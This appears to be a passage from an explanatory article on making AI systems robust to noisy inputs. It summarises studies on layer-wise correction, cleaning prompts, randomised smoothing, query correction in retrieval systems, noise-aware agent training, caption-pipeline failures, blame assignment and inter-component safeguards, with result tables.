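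The correction can also fail on noisy text. In one example task, the researchers found a useful constant for only two of six combinations of model and noise. When they changed the prompt's layout in that task instead of damaging its text, even the varying correction lowered Olmo's accuracy, by 1.3 points on altered prompts and 9.6 on the originals. Users of a closed model can't apply the method because it requires access to the model's internals.

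The effect of the correction also depends on the layer where it is made. In a preliminary test on tasks with written answers, the researchers corrected Qwen3-8B's states at different layers. The table shows the percentage of the lost score that each correction recovered.

| Benchmark | Points lost to noise | Layer 0 | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 9.5 | 105 | 106 | 80 | −31 |
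| GSM8K | 34.3 | 63 | 69 | 59 | −80 |
| TriviaQA | 35.9 | 88 | 83 | 58 | −34 |
| XSum (summaries) | 8.9 | 123 | 112 | 56 | −126 |

A figure above 100 means the model scored higher than it did on clean text, and a negative figure means the correction lowered its score. Correction worked best in the early layers, which fits the evidence from Kaplan and colleagues that models rebuild damaged words there. Late correction may also fail simply because a linear estimate of the shift is less accurate in later layers.

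### Cleaning the text, or voting over noisy copies

A model can clean the text before using it instead of adjusting internal values, as Qwen3-30B did when asked to remove invisible characters. In *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) compared this with other repairs on Llama 3 8B and the smaller Flan-T5 Large. They altered the instructions for three classification tasks but not the texts to be classified. The table gives the percentage of accuracy lost.

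| Repair | Misspelled instruction | Instruction with replaced words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 | 17.4 |
| Model cleans the instruction | 1.6 | 13.0 |
| Fine-tuned model cleans it repeatedly | 3.0 | 7.2 |
| Model votes over several cleaned versions | 3.7 | 13.0 |
| Program swaps in more predictable words | 11.0 | 18.2 |

Cleaning removed most of the harm from misspellings but only a quarter of the harm from replaced words. A model can detect the misspelling in "Evaluane the sentiment", but "Estimating the emotion" contains none. Making the text more predictable did more harm than good, presumably because the most likely word is often not the original one. Agrawal and colleagues chose edits that lowered accuracy, so random typos would probably have done less harm.

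Cleaning a question is harder than cleaning an instruction, because the facts in a question may appear only once. In *Robustness of Prompting*, Mu, Chu and colleagues (2025) had a model correct arithmetic problems before solving them. Average accuracy over six benchmarks was 84.3% on clean questions. Wrong or shuffled letters lowered it to 77.5%, and the method raised it to 82.2%. Homophones lowered it to 72.2%, and the method raised it to 81.7%.

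Correction doesn't account for all of this gain, because the method also adds a tailored prompt for solving the corrected problem. Ordinary step-by-step prompting, without a separate correction step, reached 80.2% and 79.0% on the same two kinds of noise. The damaged questions were probably also easier to repair than randomly damaged ones, because a language model wrote them under instructions to keep them understandable.

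Randomised smoothing takes the opposite approach by adding noise. The system makes many randomly altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and returns the most common answer. A small change to the original input barely changes the mix of copies, so an answer that leads by a wide margin will remain the most common.

The winning answer may still be wrong. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model answers 70% of the noisy copies correctly. A vote over five independent copies is then right 84% of the time, and more copies would bring it close to 100%. If the model answers only 40% of the copies correctly, a vote over five is right 32% of the time, and more copies bring it close to zero. Zhou and colleagues therefore point out that smoothing can't make up for a model that does badly on noisy text. Voting can average out errors that differ between copies, but not a shift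 that affects them all. It also requires running the model many times for each question.

### Correcting queries and retraining a retriever

In a system that searches documents, an engineer can correct the question before either component receives it, or retrain the retriever to cope with the errors. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested both methods in *QE-RAG*, using questions from six datasets, including Natural Questions and HotpotQA. They added spelling mistakes, neighbouring-key typos, and confusions between similar-looking characters in a ratio of 3:1:1. In each affected question, each word had a 30% chance of being selected, and each character in a selected word had a 30% chance of being corrupted.

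The first experiment, which Maloyan's proof suggests, used the clean question for only one of the two steps, retrieval or generation. On both datasets tested, either change improved the answers, and using the clean question for both steps worked best. So the errors in the question harmed the answers through both retrieval and generation.

They then ran complete systems, with BGE as the retriever and Llama-3-8B or Qwen2-7B as the generator. The table gives F1 scores multiplied by 100, averaged over the six datasets and both generators. The last column is an estimate that assumes the intact questions score the same in both tests.

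| System | All questions intact | 20% with errors | Questions with errors (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41.8 | 38.0 | 23 |
| Model corrects every question first | 27.9 | 26.9 | 23 |
| Retrained retriever | 42.3 | 39.1 | 26 |
| Retrained retriever and trained corrector | 42.3 | 40.2 | 31 |

Errors in the questions cut the standard system's score by nearly half, from about 42 to 23. When the generator was told to correct every question first, the score on misspelled questions did not improve, and the score on intact ones fell by a third. Zhang and colleagues attribute this loss to overcorrection, in which a model replaces unusual but correct wording with something more common, but that seems unlikely to explain all of it. Llama's score on intact TriviaQA questions fell from 63 to 34 even though none needed correcting, so the model may sometimes have added text or answered the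 question instead of correcting it.

To retrain the retriever, the researchers used misspelled questions *q′* from HotpotQA, each with a relevant document *d⁺* and several irrelevant ones *d⁻*. They minimised

loss = −log [ *e*^(sim(*q′*, *d⁺*)/τ) / ( *e*^(sim(*q′*, *d⁺*)/τ) + sum over *d⁻* of *e*^(sim(*q′*, *d⁻*)/τ) ) ],

where sim is cosine similarity and τ controls how strongly differences in similarity count. The loss falls as the misspelled question moves closer to the right document and away from the wrong ones. The retriever in the standard system had the same kind of training on clean questions, so the comparison isolates the effect of the errors in the training data.

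Retraining recovered only about 3 of the 19 points lost to errors, by the estimate in the table. The generator still received the misspelled question, and some searches presumably still failed. Adding a corrector fine-tuned to use retrieved documents raised the recovery to nearly half of the lost points. Unlike the untrained corrector, this one did not harm questions without errors.

The retrained retriever also helped on the other datasets, although all the training questions came from HotpotQA. On HotpotQA, the score of the system with Llama fell slightly, from 34.8 to 33.3, with errors in 20% of the questions. The same program made the errors for training and testing, so the results don't show whether these repairs would help with other noise, such as a film title that a speech recogniser has turned into different words.

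### Training agents with unreliable users and tools

In an agent, the component to make more robust is usually the language model, because the engineer often can't control the users or the tools. *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 models in simulated environments where users made ambiguous requests, changed their minds or added irrelevant details. Tools sometimes failed, returned incomplete or false results, or added unnecessary text to their results.

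The training used reinforcement learning. The agent attempted each task 64 times, and the method reinforced attempts that did better than average:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

The researchers added noise to at most half of the attempts and calculated separate averages for clean and noisy attempts. With a single average, a good attempt with a faulty tool might look poor beside attempts in which everything worked. Training began without noise, and the researchers increased its amount and difficulty whenever the success rate with noise came within 5 percentage points of the rate without it.

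The next table shows success rates, in percent, averaged over six kinds of task, including retail service, air travel and deliveries. The noisy tasks come from AgentNoiseBench. The training without noise used the same basic algorithm as the training with noise.

| Model | Added training | Clean | Noisy | Share kept under noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | none | 19.3 | 14.9 | 77% |
| Qwen3-8B | without noise | 28.6 | 22.1 | 77% |
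| Qwen3-8B | with noise | 29.9 | 25.9 | 86% |
| Qwen3-32B | none | 28.7 | 21.5 | 75% |
| Qwen3-32B | without noise | 35.9 | 27.5 | 76% |
| Qwen3-32B | with noise | 37.7 | 32.1 | 85% |

Ordinary training made the agents better at the tasks but hardly changed the share of performance they lost to noise. Training with noise reduced that share from about 23% to about 14% and slightly improved their scores without noise. In noisy retail tasks, the 8-billion-parameter agent made fewer tool calls per task (11.4, versus 13.7 after ordinary training) and wrote about twice as much.

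Adding noise to every training attempt made the smaller model worse at delivery tasks than training without noise. On tasks with noise, it succeeded 13.3% of the time, compared with 16.0% after training without noise and 21.5% after the full method. On clean tasks, it succeeded 14.8% of the time, compared with 21.3% after training without noise. Chen and colleagues think that uncontrolled noise destabilises training.

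Several of the same researchers created AgentNoiseBench, and its noise resembles the noise in the training. The gains therefore show that agents can learn to handle noise like that in their training, and that doing so improves the outcome of a whole run. They don't show that the agents would cope better with typos, which neither the training nor the benchmark includes.

### A better detector and a worse caption

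Removing a component's mistakes can make the final output worse. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) reports an example in a system that writes captions for photographs. A visual detector lists words for what it finds in the image, each with a confidence score. A language model, much simpler than today's, uses those words to write 500 likely captions without access to the image. A reranker then compares the captions with the image and picks one.

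One photograph shows a teddy bear wearing glasses and sitting on a keyboard. The detector wrongly listed a computer, and the system produced the caption "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer." Nushi and colleagues then replaced the detector's list with a correct one, which left out the computer and gave every remaining word full confidence. The new caption described "a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear", although the photograph showed no person.

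The language model had learned from ordinary captions, in which people, not teddy bears, wear glasses. Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, suggest that the change in confidence mattered, though they say the exact cause is hard to establish. The detector had originally given "glasses" a score of 0.63, and the system left glasses out of the caption. With the score at 1, the system favoured a sentence that mentioned glasses, and the language model added a person to wear them.

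They contrast this with a program that calculates taxes. Fixing a part that miscalculates a person's income should never make a correct tax return wrong, because each later part has an exact rule for every valid income. A learned component has no such rule, and it may even have learned to compensate for the usual mistakes of the component before it, so that a perfect input is unlike those it was trained on.

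The teddy bear is a single case, but correcting the detector helped on average. In the main experiment, Nushi and colleagues paid people online to correct each component's output for 1,000 images, ran the rest of the system on the corrected output, and had people rate the resulting captions.

| Corrected output | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
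| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three components | 86.9% |

Correcting the activities, such as "holding" or "riding", seems to have been useless or slightly harmful, though a difference of about one point could be chance. The language model often couldn't make a sensible sentence from the corrected words and wrote captions like "A woman holding an office".

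The system's designers had expected the detector to be the best place to start, but correcting the reranker helped more. That comparison favours the reranker somewhat, because it comes last and people corrected it by choosing the final caption from its top ten. A real reranker would be unlikely to choose as well. The experiment also kept the other components fixed, whereas engineers could retrain the language model on the improved word lists.

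### Finding the component to repair

Human corrections show which repair would help, but they are expensive. The full set for those 1,000 images cost $1,850. Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026), in *SETA*, propose an automatic way of assigning blame. Their program runs the system on a clean input and a noisy version of it, and checks whether each component's output has changed more than a rule for that component allows. An image classifier, for example, should give both versions the same label. For each component *i*, the program calculates

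*F*ᵢ = failures in which component *i* broke its rule / all failures

blameᵢ = *F*ᵢ / (sum of *F* over all components).

If a detector breaks its rule in 80 of 100 failures and a classifier does so in 40, the detector's blame score is two thirds and the classifier's is one third. But the classifier may have broken its rule only because the detector sent it the wrong part of the image. A high score therefore doesn't mean that repairing the component would help, and Chowdhury and D'Souza acknowledge that the scores are correlational.

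The definition of failure adds to the problem. A run counts as a failure if any component breaks its rule, even if a later component masks the change and the final output stays correct. The program also counts a fault against a component that ran on the clean input but not on the noisy one. If fog keeps the detector from finding a speed sign, the system never calls the classifier that should have read it, but the program still attributes part of the failure to the classifier.

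Chowdhury and D'Souza tested the method on a railway inspection system, a group of image classifiers, and software that reads text in photographs, but not on language models. The blame scores for the railway system are hard to interpret because they don't add up to 1, as the definition requires. For one kind of image noise, they total only 0.25. In the classifier test, the program estimated each classifier's accuracy to within about 2 points but misidentified the worst one because the bottom two differed by less than 0.2 points.

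Blame scores are still an easy way to choose which components to examine first. To test whether repairing a suspect component would improve the result, an engineer can then replace its noisy output with its clean output and rerun the later steps.

### Safeguards between components

Engineers can also make a system more robust by adding checks between components, without changing the components themselves. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, studied 150 failures of systems with several AI components, 97 from the public records of 12 open-source projects and 53 from companies' private reports. They found that 25% of the failures began in retrieval, 21% in generation, 19% in tools, 19% in the software that coordinates the components, and 16% in the way components exchange data.

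In 51% of the incidents, the system kept running and passed its routine checks while giving wrong or poor results. Such failures took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. These figures may not be typical of all failures, because the study included only incidents that had a documented cause and either affected users or alerted an on-call engineer. It left out any that nobody noticed.

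In one incident, a scheduled job rebuilt a document index with a newer embedding model, but the system still used the old model to convert questions into vectors. The average similarity between questions and retrieved documents fell from 0.78 to 0.41. The retriever kept returning documents, and the generator wrote fluent answers from irrelevant text for nine days before a user complained. The newer model might have worked well if the engineers had used it for the questions too.

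Paul and Nandy tested safeguards by building a system with six components and introducing 23 faults, one for each type of failure they had identified. They ran each fault 100 times with and without each safeguard. The results come from these experiments, not from the 150 incidents.

| Safeguard | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | stops using a component after repeated errors and sends a fallback response | faults reached 0.4 components on average, down from 3.8 |
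| Quality gate | checks whether documents are relevant and whether the answer agrees with them | caught 73% of silent declines in quality |
| Isolation | gives each component its own share of memory and other resources | faults affected 28% of simultaneous requests, down from 78% |
| Meaning check | checks whether a correctly formatted output makes sense | caught 81% of such errors |
| Data-type check | checks the type of data that passes between components | eliminated 92% of failures in data exchange |

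The average recovery time fell from 28.7 minutes in a system with only basic monitoring to 8.4 minutes with three or more safeguards. Paul and Nandy note that many real systems already retry failed steps, so the benefit in practice may be smaller. Paul and Nandy also designed both the faults and the safeguards, and tested them on only one system.

The faults they describe are mostly software problems, such as a slow tool or a swapped embedding model, and a check that catches those may miss an error caused by noise. Their quality gate rejects retrieved documents whose average similarity to the question is below 0.62, so it would have caught the faulty index, where the average was 0.41. But if a transcript has "medal" in place of "metal", pages about medals may match it closely, and the gate would let them through.
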